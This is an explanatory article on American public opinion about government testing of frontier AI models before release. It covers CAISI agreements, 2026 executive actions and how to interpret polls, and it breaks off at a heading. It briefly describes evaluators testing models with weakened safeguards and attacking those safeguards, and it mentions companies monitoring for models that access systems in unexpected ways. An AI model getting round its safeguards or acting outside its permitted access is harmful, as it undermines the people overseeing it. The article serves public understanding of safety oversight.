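# Public attitudes toward government testing of AI models before release

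## What government testing before release means, and how opinion on it is measured

Pre-release testing checks an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. Governments test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work in the United States, and the AI Security Institute does it in Britain.

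In 2026, as the US government expanded its testing of AI models, pollsters asked people what they thought of it. Some respondents wanted the government to test models and have the power to stop a release. Others preferred testing by independent experts from outside both the government and the developer. Opponents objected that testing threatens free markets, or that it gives the state too much control and might enable surveillance. These positions overlap, since a person can support testing but distrust whoever does it. Counting how many people hold each view requires some understanding of what a test involves and what a poll can measure.

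### What happens in a test

A test begins when the developer gives evaluators access to an unreleased model, often in a different version from the one customers will use. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a public chatbot refuse requests such as help breaking into a computer. Evaluators measure a model's abilities on the weakened version because, if the model refused every dangerous request, they would learn little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. They can test the strength of the safeguards separately by attacking the ordinary version.

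Unreleased frontier models are also potential targets for theft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the White House's 2026 rules for such reviews, that the government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log each person's access. Officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible. Testing an earlier version is less informative because further training can change what a model can do and what it will refuse.

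Evaluators mostly test whether a model can help people cause deliberate harm. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological attacks under misuse. Hacking ability is easier to measure because evaluators can have the model find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, then count its successes. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen, so specialists instead judge whether the model's advice would help a person with some training get further than textbooks and search engines would. This leaves more room for disagreement over what counts as a bad result.

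The response to a bad result depends on the arrangement. The developer may strengthen the safeguards and submit the model again; NIST describes its agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements". The government may also leave the model unchanged and fix the systems it is likely to be used against. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the White House means to use the review period to find and fix security weaknesses that a new model could exploit. Stopping or delaying the release requires either the developer's consent or legal authority. American policy has left much of this open. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, complained of an "absence of clear guidance on how identified threats would be addressed", as quoted in JURIST's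 *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

### The American arrangements, 2023 to 2026

Voluntary testing in the United States predates the Trump administration. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, traces it to 2023, when leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would test their systems before release. According to Crowell & Moring, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 then required developers training models with very large amounts of computing power to notify the government and share their safety test results, though they did not have to hand over the models. President Trump rescinded the order at the start of his term.

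Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements on access to the models themselves in 2024 with CAISI, then named the US AI Safety Institute. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that they covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. These provide for evaluation before and after release, allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from across the government take part. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

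In April, Anthropic showed a limited group of companies and researchers its model Mythos, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. This helped push the White House toward something broader, and officials soon began meeting with industry about an executive order. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a very similar text on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences: the signed order cuts the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, and it adds the Secretary of Commerce to the consultations.

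Section 3 of the White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers testing. Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process that would measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross it after consulting other officials. The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use the framework to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under a closing disclaimer, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,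 or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners. Release to the general public comes later, at a time the order does not fix. Many summaries, including Crowell & Moring's and JURIST's, describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The difference matters when comparing the order with a poll question about it.

The White House completed the framework in early August. It applies only to closed models, which users can access through the developer's service but cannot download. Axios' sources found that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

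The latest step is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September and which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the approach as self-regulatory and centred on independent audits and internal controls. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the document uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, to refer broadly to AI. The word ordinarily means a system far beyond human ability, so a pollster who used the official term would risk having respondents answer about such systems rather than AI in general.

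At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the signatories (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI) set deadlines. They agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a plan for technical controls by that date. By 31 January 2027, they are to set minimum internal standards for those controls, and a committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

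### Five choices inside one question

A pollster might ask, "Do you support or oppose government safety testing of powerful AI models before release?" This question leaves five choices open. Even with only two options for each, a respondent who says yes could be supporting any of 32 different policies.

The word "government" covers both a civilian measurement office such as CAISI and the NSA, and people who are comfortable with one as the tester may not be comfortable with the other. The law firm Ropes & Gray called the NSA's role under the June order a significant institutional choice, since it puts an intelligence agency in the lead rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The September accord adds an auditor hired by the company itself. People asked about "independent experts" could think of university scientists, a nonprofit laboratory, or a paid audit firm.

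Government testing can be voluntary or required. A company may decline a voluntary review without legal penalty, whereas a required review is a legal condition of release. Both the CAISI agreements and the June order are formally voluntary, but in practice the distinction is less clear. Levi and colleagues observe that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner, and Ropes & Gray expect voluntary schemes with wide participation to become a standard that everyone has to meet. Still, a poll question about whether government should *require* testing concerns a law that the order expressly does not create. Strong support for such a requirement is therefore not an endorsement of the existing scheme, and could equally reflect dissatisfaction with it.

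The word "safety" covers a wider range of harms than it suggests. The June order covers only cyber capabilities, while CAISI's remit is national security, which is wider. Under the accord, the companies are to monitor whether their models access "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so the concern there is a model that misbehaves without anyone misusing it. Survey respondents who worry about their jobs, or about a child who talks to a chatbot, may well support "safety testing", though a hacking benchmark has no bearing on either worry. Unless the question names the harms, the pollster cannot know which ones led to the answer.

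The choice with the largest consequences is whether the government has the power to block, meaning the legal authority to stop a release because of what testing found. An official with access to a model can examine it for a month, find it alarming and still have no lawful way to hold it back. Crowell & Moring read the June order as giving the government no ability to stop a public launch, although the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models that same month amounted to licensing in practice. Survey questions about models having to "pass" a test, or about government "approving" them, include the power to block even though they appear to be only about testing.

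The benchmarking process under the June order is classified, and agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The White House also did not plan to publish its testing framework, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, 28 groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some portions may have to stay confidential but warned that a secret process could erode public trust. A respondent who hears "government testing" may picture published ratings like those for car crash tests, but the order does not promise any.

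### How to read a poll on the subject

A poll estimates the views of a large population from the answers of a small sample, and its reliability depends first on how the pollster found the sample. For a probability panel, the pollster draws people at random, typically from a list of postal addresses, and invites them to join. Because everyone on the list had a known chance of selection, statisticians can calculate how far the result is likely to differ from the population's views by chance. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and for small rewards. The pollster then weights the answers, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and past vote.

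Weighting corrects only for differences that the pollster knows about and can measure. This is a particular concern in polls about AI, because people who take online surveys for small payments may be more comfortable with computers than other people of the same age and education. Probability panels can be skewed too, since most people invited ignore the invitation, and those who accept may differ from those who don't. These panels are also expensive, so quick polls on a news event tend to use opt-in samples.

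The margin of error describes how far a poll result may be from the true figure because of chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gave a certain answer, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If 50 percent of 1,000 respondents support testing, the margin is about 3 points either way, meaning that 95 of 100 such samples would give a result within 3 points of the true figure. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents. Weighting widens the margin somewhat.

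News stories often quote the margin of error for the whole sample when discussing smaller groups, such as Republicans or adults under 30, whose margins are larger. The table gives the margins for smaller groups, assuming simple random samples and answers near 50 percent.

| Number of respondents | Margin for one group (points) | Margin for the difference between two groups of this size (points) |
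|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 300 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 9.8 | 13.9 |

If 300 Democrats and 300 Republicans differ by 6 points on testing, chance alone could explain the gap. The right-hand column also applies to two separate polls taken months apart, so an apparent 4-point rise between two polls of 1,000 people may also be due to chance. The calculation is not strictly justified for opt-in samples. Many pollsters report a margin for them anyway, assuming that weighting has removed the bias, and that figure is best treated as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

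A poll's margin of error doesn't account for the wording of the question, which can move results by much more than 3 points on an unfamiliar subject. Few people have a settled opinion on CAISI or on classified benchmarks. Many form one on the spot from the question's wording, and some tend to agree with whatever the pollster proposes, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. As a hypothetical example, suppose 40 percent of people really favour government testing, 30 percent oppose it and 30 percent have no view, and two thirds of those without a view agree with any reasonable-sounding statement. In one poll, 60 percent would agree that government should test AI models. In another poll of the same people, 50 percent would agree that companies should be free to release models without government tests.

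A forced-choice question reduces the problem because respondents must pick between two or more stated alternatives, usually with a "not sure" option, and cannot simply agree. But the result then depends heavily on the alternative. Testing is easier to choose over "letting companies decide for themselves" than over "staying ahead of China", and neither result is comparable with a plain support-or-oppose figure. It is good practice to show the alternatives in random order, since some respondents favour whichever they read first. The "not sure" share also matters, because when a poll does not offer that option, people without an opinion are spread among the other answers.

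The best evidence about the effect of wording comes from a split sample, in which the pollster randomly assigns each half of the respondents a different version of a question. Any difference between the halves beyond chance must come from the wording. This holds reasonably well even on an opt-in panel, because the panel's peculiarities affect both halves alike. Comparisons between polls by different firms are much weaker evidence, because the sample, the date and the preceding questions also differ.

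Many of the organisations that pay for polls on AI policy also campaign on it, some for binding rules and others for leaving companies alone. A sponsor with a cause can shape the published results without falsifying anything, because it chooses which of the five choices to mention, which argument respondents read just before they answer, and which results go into the press release. The respondents did give those answers, so the numbers are still evidence, but readers need the full questionnaire to judge what they are evidence of. It should contain every question in the order people saw it, along with the number of respondents behind each figure. A sponsored result is much more convincing when a pollster with no stake in the outcome, or a sponsor with the opposite stake, gets a similar one.

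## The view that government should test models and be able to stop a release

People who hold this view want government evaluators to examine a frontier model before release and officials to be able to block it if the results are bad. Humans First, a conservative group that fears AI will eliminate livelihoods, supports "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before companies deploy them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Some Democrats in Congress also want something stronger than voluntary review, and one of Trump's own economic advisers briefly argued for a similar system.

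### Why supporters want a check before release

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new prescription drug or a new type of airliner until a federal agency has approved it, because buyers cannot judge the danger and mistakes can kill people. Supporters think a model that can break into computer networks should be treated the same way. The case for testing AI is stronger in one respect, because a patient chooses to take a medicine, whereas a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. The developer and its customers bear little of that loss, so they have less reason to prevent it.

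But many dangerous products go on sale without such a check. Most software reaches customers with no official review. American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall if it later finds a defect. This system works fairly well when manufacturers test honestly and a recall can fix most of the problem. Supporters of government testing doubt that either condition holds for AI.

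People who hold this view doubt that companies will test honestly because of the companies' incentives. A developer that finds a serious fault just before a launch can delay, losing money and perhaps its lead over competitors, or release the model anyway. Many voters share this doubt. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a May 2026 poll of Republicans, 82 percent agreed that Big Tech companies developing powerful AI "should not be allowed to police themselves". The result may overstate their doubt, because people tend to agree with statements put to them and "police themselves" is not a neutral phrase.

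Distrust of companies' own tests also doesn't justify government testing by itself, since an independent laboratory could run the tests. But a laboratory can do no more than publish that a model failed, and only the government can forbid the company to release it.

The other doubt concerns recalls. Once a developer lets people download a model, it cannot get the copies back, and anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards. A developer can, however, switch off a closed model. In June 2026, the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and, as the Center for American Progress describes, forced their removal from public access. Switching off a model does not undo an attack already carried out with it, so there is still a reason to test closed models before release. That reason is much stronger for downloadable models, but the White House's August framework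 leaves them out.

### Kevin Hassett's comparison with drug approval

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order that would require future AI models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, as quoted in Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Hassett wanted every AI lab to go through the process, and CAISI might have become the reviewer, according to The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026).

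The comparison with drug approval is strongest on the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its drug is safe and effective, and if the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. A software company can normally release what it likes, and the government has to act afterwards if something goes wrong.

Many Americans preferred the stricter rule for AI before Hassett spoke. In September 2025 the polling firm Bullfinch Group asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Seventy-six percent said yes and 12 percent said no, according to *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress. The question listed just before it was about whether people could use AI dangerously, for instance to develop biological or nuclear weapons. If respondents saw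 the questions in that order, the earlier one may have made them more cautious.

The comparison with the FDA fits less well on who does the testing. Companies pay for and run most drug trials, and FDA staff review the design and the data. Copying this system would leave much of the testing to AI developers, which is a problem for people who object to companies evaluating their own models. CAISI's evaluators test models directly, so they already do more of the testing themselves than the FDA usually does.

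A bigger difficulty is the word "proven", because safety is harder to prove for a general-purpose model than for a drug. A drug has a stated use and dose, and researchers can compare patients who took it with patients who did not. A general-purpose model has countless uses, and the harm it does may depend on what a determined attacker tries. Evaluators who get past the safeguards have found a real weakness, but if they fail, someone more skilled might still succeed.

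The FDA approves cancer drugs with severe side effects because the benefits to patients outweigh them. White House officials initially set a much higher standard in the June dispute with Anthropic. They said the company could release its restricted models again only if it guaranteed that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of its frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Security experts said this might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. A law requiring models to be literally "proven safe" could keep every capable model off the market, so legislators would have to decide how much risk to accept and for what benefit.

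A review on the FDA's timetable would also be too slow for many AI models, which would be out of date by the time they were approved. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, after trials that usually take years. AI developers may replace their leading models several times in that period.

Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, objects mainly to the choice of regulator. The FDA is a civilian agency created by Congress. It takes public comments on its rules and publishes its evaluations, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Under the draft order that Trump declined to sign in May, the NSA would have evaluated models in secret. Görgen argues that this would not be a safety review, because it would only let an intelligence agency learn what a model can do before the public does.

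The White House backed away from Hassett's comparison to drug approval almost immediately. Görgen writes that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, reportedly played down the remark inside the administration. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Fox Business that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months anyway, and he wanted the government to strengthen American computer systems rather than constrain American companies. The signed order keeps little of what Hassett described, because it disclaims any requirement for government approval before release, the central feature of drug approval.

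### How many people hold the view

Besides the Demand Progress survey, three polls from 2026 asked questions close to this view. Verasight, a survey company, sponsored its own poll of 1,690 adults in June and reported the results in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Its panel combines probability and opt-in recruitment: some members are recruited at random, by post and text message, and others through targeted online recruitment. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation used opt-in panels to survey 2,509 adults nationwide in February, as described in its *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

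| Poll | Proposal | In favour (%) | Against (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, adults | Federal authority to block a system "found to pose a risk" | 80 | about 20 | apparently not offered |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republican voters | Federal authority to delay release if experts find a serious cyber or biological threat | 81 | 8 | 10 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, Republican voters | Trump's possible plan for federal testing before release | 77 | 13 | 11 |
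| Program for Public Consultation, adults | A government-designed test for new AI that makes important decisions about people | 78 | not reported | not reported |
| Demand Progress, adults | Companies must prove systems safe before release | 76 | 12 | 12 |

Support is between 76 and 81 percent in every row. Verasight and the Maryland researchers, who do not campaign for AI rules, found about as much support as the two advocacy groups did, so advocacy sponsorship is unlikely to explain the majority. But respondents gave nearly the same answer whether the proposal was to test, delay, block or demand proof. Many were probably reacting to the general idea of a safety check, so their answers are weak evidence of which version they would choose.

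#### Verasight

Verasight's question comes closest to the full view because it includes the power to block a release. The company asked whether people supported letting federal officials stop an AI system's release if the system "is found to pose a risk". About 45 percent strongly supported this, 36 percent supported it less strongly and 6 percent strongly opposed it. Support was similar among Democrats (83 percent) and Republicans (80 percent). One of Verasight's two accounts gives overall support as 80 percent and the last day of interviews as 19 June, while the other gives 81 percent and 29 June.

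Under this condition, respondents must assume that someone has already found a risk, but they aren't told who found it or how serious it is. Almost any powerful model poses some risk, so officials could read the proposal as permission to block nearly all of them. Respondents more likely imagined a clearly dangerous model, which few people would want a company to release.

The survey also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety. The government was chosen by 49 percent of respondents and the companies by 16 percent, while 35 percent were not sure. Among those who chose a side, 75 percent chose the government. That is close to the 80 percent who supported the power to block, so the drop to 49 percent may be due more to the "not sure" option than to any preference for the companies.

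Verasight ran the poll while the export controls on Anthropic's models were in force, so respondents answered a question about blocking a release while the government was restricting one. The dispute probably had a limited effect on the results, because 56 percent of respondents said they were not familiar enough with it to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model's safety.

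#### Americans for Responsible Innovation

ARI's question about delay is more precise than Verasight's. It specifies "national security experts", a "serious" cybersecurity or biological threat, and a delay that lasts until the risks are addressed. Among Republican voters, 81 percent said yes. Such a delay is easier to accept than a permanent block, and the wording still presents the experts' judgment as correct.

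In the same poll, 71 percent of respondents chose the statement that "independent security testing should be required by law for the most advanced AI systems", which does not specify that the government would do the testing. Another 17 percent preferred that companies voluntarily test their own systems, and 12 percent wanted release without any testing standards, mandatory or voluntary. Respondents could not choose "not sure" or voluntary review by the government, which was the policy Trump adopted the following month. The result is good evidence that few Republican voters were content with self-testing, but it does not show how many would have accepted Trump's order.

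Morning Consult also asked these voters about the drug comparison, two days after Hassett made it. Half wanted a safety review like the FDA's for new medicines, 41 percent said the government must approve AI systems as safe and secure before release, and 9 percent chose "neither". The first two answers describe almost the same policy, because an FDA review ends in approval or refusal. Together, 91 percent chose some form of government review, but anyone who was unsure or preferred a voluntary scheme had to choose "neither" or a stronger policy than they wanted.

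The order of the questions may have raised support throughout. The poll began by asking how worried respondents were that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI to cause serious harm. The next question described federal testing as a plan President Trump was considering, which may have made it more attractive to Republicans. ARI also had a position to promote. In the week it published the poll, it urged the White House to require tests for cyberattack and weapons risks and to set up permanent enforcement in the Commerce Department, according to Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House’s AI Oversight Proposals*.

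#### The survey of battleground areas

The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in political battlegrounds want a government-designed test to ensure AI models are safe. The poll it describes matches a second survey by the Program for Public Consultation, which covered 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts between 27 May and 25 June. Support for the test ranged from 71 to 85 percent across the states and districts.

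The proposal in the Program for Public Consultation's questionnaire, *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), was narrower than the newspaper's summary of it. It concerned AI programs that help decide matters such as health insurance claims, loan applications and hiring. The test would check that they follow regulations, protect private data and avoid unintended bias. A person refused a loan without explanation could favour this test and have no opinion on whether a frontier model can help someone attack a power station. The survey shows that Americans in competitive areas are comfortable with the government testing some AI before use, but its questions didn't cover the testing that CAISI does.

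#### Evidence from other polls

Two more surveys by organisations with an interest in AI policy had similar results. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety-Test AI* reports that 88 percent of voters want evaluations for national security. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative offered.

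A survey of a probability panel gives some evidence that these majorities are not just a product of who joins online panels. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that, of 1,320 adults surveyed between 16 June and 19 July, 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. Eighty percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said it had done too little. The researchers did not ask about testing, and some of the 68 percent may have had quite different rules in mind.

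### Critics who find voluntary review too weak

The June order disappointed some supporters of government testing. In *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump’s Latest AI Executive Order*, Beyer accepted that frontier models pose real risks but called the order's "largely voluntary and classified approach" insufficient. He said companies could still release powerful models without "meaningful evaluation or review". He also worried that agencies might redirect existing federal grants toward AI vulnerabilities without clear safeguards or accountability.

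Part of the objection to voluntary testing is that the developers whose models most need it may not take part. A developer that has skimped on safeguards or is in a hurry has more reason to stay away than a careful one that expects its model to pass. The largest American developers have agreed to work with CAISI, which weakens the objection for now. But they could change their minds if a test threatens an expensive launch, and a new competitor may never join.

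In Beyer's view, secrecy makes the problem worse. If the government doesn't publish its standards or results, outsiders can't tell whether a company took part, whether its model did badly, or whether anyone fixed the faults. Public embarrassment is one of the few ways to pressure a company that has no legal duty to cooperate, and it requires published results.

Defenders of the order could reply that the government had plenty of power when it wanted to use it. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's models only weeks after Trump signed the order, which disclaimed licensing. The Center for American Progress regards the controls as licensing in practice and objects that Congress never explicitly authorised it. This criticism differs from Beyer's, but both can be true. The order gives officials no way to stop a dangerous release, and they instead used another law with little explanation. A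 statute could set the test, the grounds for refusal and a right of appeal in advance. Someone who wants the government to be able to block releases could therefore object to the way it blocked these models.

No question in the table offered a choice between the June order and a mandatory version of it. The answers are consistent with Beyer's complaint, but they do not show how many people share it.

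### Support for testing and support for a slowdown

Some people want AI development as a whole to slow down, which is a separate demand from testing. Testing applies to one model at a time, and a model that passes can be released. A slowdown would hold back development even if every model passed, perhaps through limits on computing power or a compulsory wait between generations of models. A ban would stop certain work altogether.

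Hassett presented his proposal as "a clear road map" for companies and did not suggest that they should develop AI more slowly. By contrast, someone who thinks AI development should stop may see testing as a way to make continuing it respectable.

Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September 2026. Most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports similar unease in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slowly. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*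 (Labow, 2026). None of these results measures support for testing or for a particular way of slowing development.

In Verasight's poll, 80 percent of adults favour the power to block a release, while 64 percent in another poll think AI is developing too fast. Together, these figures imply that between 16 and 36 percent of adults favour the power to block without thinking that AI is developing too fast, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The polls took place months apart, so this range is only approximate, but a good part of the support for blocking dangerous models seems to come from people who are content with the pace of development or would like it to be faster.

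Some people might accept slower AI progress in return for oversight without wanting the slowdown itself. In the Demand Progress survey, 54 percent preferred more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress", 23 percent preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23 percent were unsure. The size of the slowdown would depend on how the review is designed. A 30-day test that nearly every model passes would barely affect the pace, while a ten-month review like the FDA's would slow it considerably.

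People who want a slowdown may also have worries that no safety test would address. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

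## The view that independent experts should do the testing

Some supporters of pre-release testing trust neither the government nor the developer to do it, and would leave it to university scientists, nonprofit laboratories or specialist firms. Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes this idea to state legislatures. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government "can't keep pace" with the technology and that nobody can trust industry "to grade its own homework".

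### Why neither the government nor the developer

Supporters of independent testing share the doubts about developers testing their own models, but add that the government has its own interests. An administration has a reason to go easy on American companies' models if it wants them to stay ahead of China, and a reason to be harsh if it is feuding with a company. The NSA, which decides what models the June order covers, defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones. It may therefore see a model that is good at hacking as a useful tool as well as a threat.

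Government evaluators also answer to politicians, who can overrule or replace them. An outside laboratory with a scientific reputation to protect is harder to pressure. During the June dispute over Anthropic's models, a published assessment from such a laboratory would have helped people judge whether the danger justified the export controls and whether anything had changed when the government lifted them.

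The argument from expertise is less clear-cut. Few people can test a frontier model well, and AI companies can pay them far more than the civil service can. Independent laboratories can also pay more than the government, and they can hire faster. But in some areas the government knows more than anyone outside it. Judging whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon may require secrets that most outside experts cannot see, and CAISI's agreements already allow for testing in classified environments. Independent laboratories are better suited to studying harms that involve no secrets, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm.

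### Gallup's 2025 survey

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology, asked American adults who should test the safety of AI systems before release. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72 percent said independent experts should "conduct safety tests and evaluations", 48 percent said the government should and 37 percent said each company should.

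The three figures add up to 157 percent, so respondents could choose more than one answer, and the 48 percent figure for the government does not mean that most Americans reject government testing. At least 20 percent must have chosen both independent experts and the government, because 72 percent chose experts and 48 percent chose the government, which adds up to 120 percent. The overlap could be as high as 48 percent if everyone who chose the government also chose experts. Between 24 and 52 percent therefore chose experts without the government, and no more than 28 percent chose the government without experts.

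People who leave out the government also don't necessarily oppose it. Someone who thinks experts would do the job best but would be content with CAISI gives the same answer as someone who wants the government to have no part in testing. To tell these two groups apart, a pollster has to ask directly about government testing. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) did this a few months later in a survey of 1,202 adults. It found that 79 percent favoured requiring AI programs to pass a government test if they make decisions that affect people's lives. Like the 2026 version, that question was not about the kind of testing CAISI does, and acquiescence may have raised the figure. Even so, the gap between 79 and 48 percent suggests that many people who would not pick the government as a tester would accept it as one.

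Many people also support both kinds of testing. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, 89 percent supported independent review before release and 80 percent supported the government's power to block a risky system, so at least 69 percent must have supported both.

Gallup's wording probably increased support for the expert option. "Independent" and "experts" are both favorable words, while "the government" and "each company" are neutral at best. If Gallup had offered "government scientists" and "private audit firms" instead, the gap might have been much smaller. Gallup also did not specify whether testing would be compulsory or what would happen to a model that failed.

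Gallup also asked who should write the rules for AI companies. Fifty-four percent chose the government, and 53 percent wanted companies to create a shared set of rules. Only 16 percent would let each company write its own rules, but 37 percent would let each company run its own tests. Many people apparently see writing rules and testing models as separate jobs that different bodies could do, and most proposals for independent testing also divide the work this way.

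These answers predate the events of 2026, so few respondents could have had a particular government testing programme in mind. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) summarises a follow-up survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, but its main findings concern AI use, trust and training, and include no new figure on who people think should do the testing.

### Navigator's October 2026 poll

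For *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three bodies they most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside the government and the AI industry came first, picked by 48 percent. A new federal agency for AI, "similar to the Food and Drug Administration", came next with 33 percent. AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, were each picked by 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted none of the bodies listed.

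Regulating covers much more than testing. A regulator also writes rules and punishes companies that break them, which independent experts cannot do without legal authority. Respondents who picked experts may have wanted an agency run by specialists rather than politicians, or they may have just named the people whose judgment they respect.

The 33 percent for a new agency also does not measure trust in government as a whole. If the 83 percent of respondents who trusted at least one body had each picked three, the shares would add up to 249 percent, but the four that Navigator reports add up to 123 percent. Many people must have picked fewer than three, or picked bodies that Navigator's article does not mention, which might include existing agencies. In the same poll, 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted less, so most people supported more regulation even though only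 a third picked a new agency.

Fathom (2025) found in a survey with 2,036 interviews that 56 percent trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50 percent trusted technology companies and 35 percent the federal government. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that independent experts and nonprofits were again the most trusted in its next survey. Fathom campaigns for independent testing, but experts also came first in surveys by Gallup and Navigator.

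| Poll | Task | Independent experts (%) | Government (%) | AI companies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Test AI systems before release | 72 | 48 | 37 |
| Fathom, 2025 | Govern AI | 56 | 35 (federal government) | 50 |
| Navigator Research, 2026 | Regulate AI | 48 | 33 (new federal agency) | 21 |

Navigator asked respondents to choose whom they trust *most*, from a longer list and for a broader task, so the drop from 72 to 48 percent in the table does not mean that people have lost confidence in experts.

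The public does not always prefer experts to the government. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 adults which groups should decide on the development of very advanced systems. Government regulatory agencies were among the top three choices, along with international and independent scientific organisations, and AI companies came fourth. People may associate "regulatory agencies" with inspectors and scientists, but "the federal government" with Congress and the president.

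### How proposals divide the work

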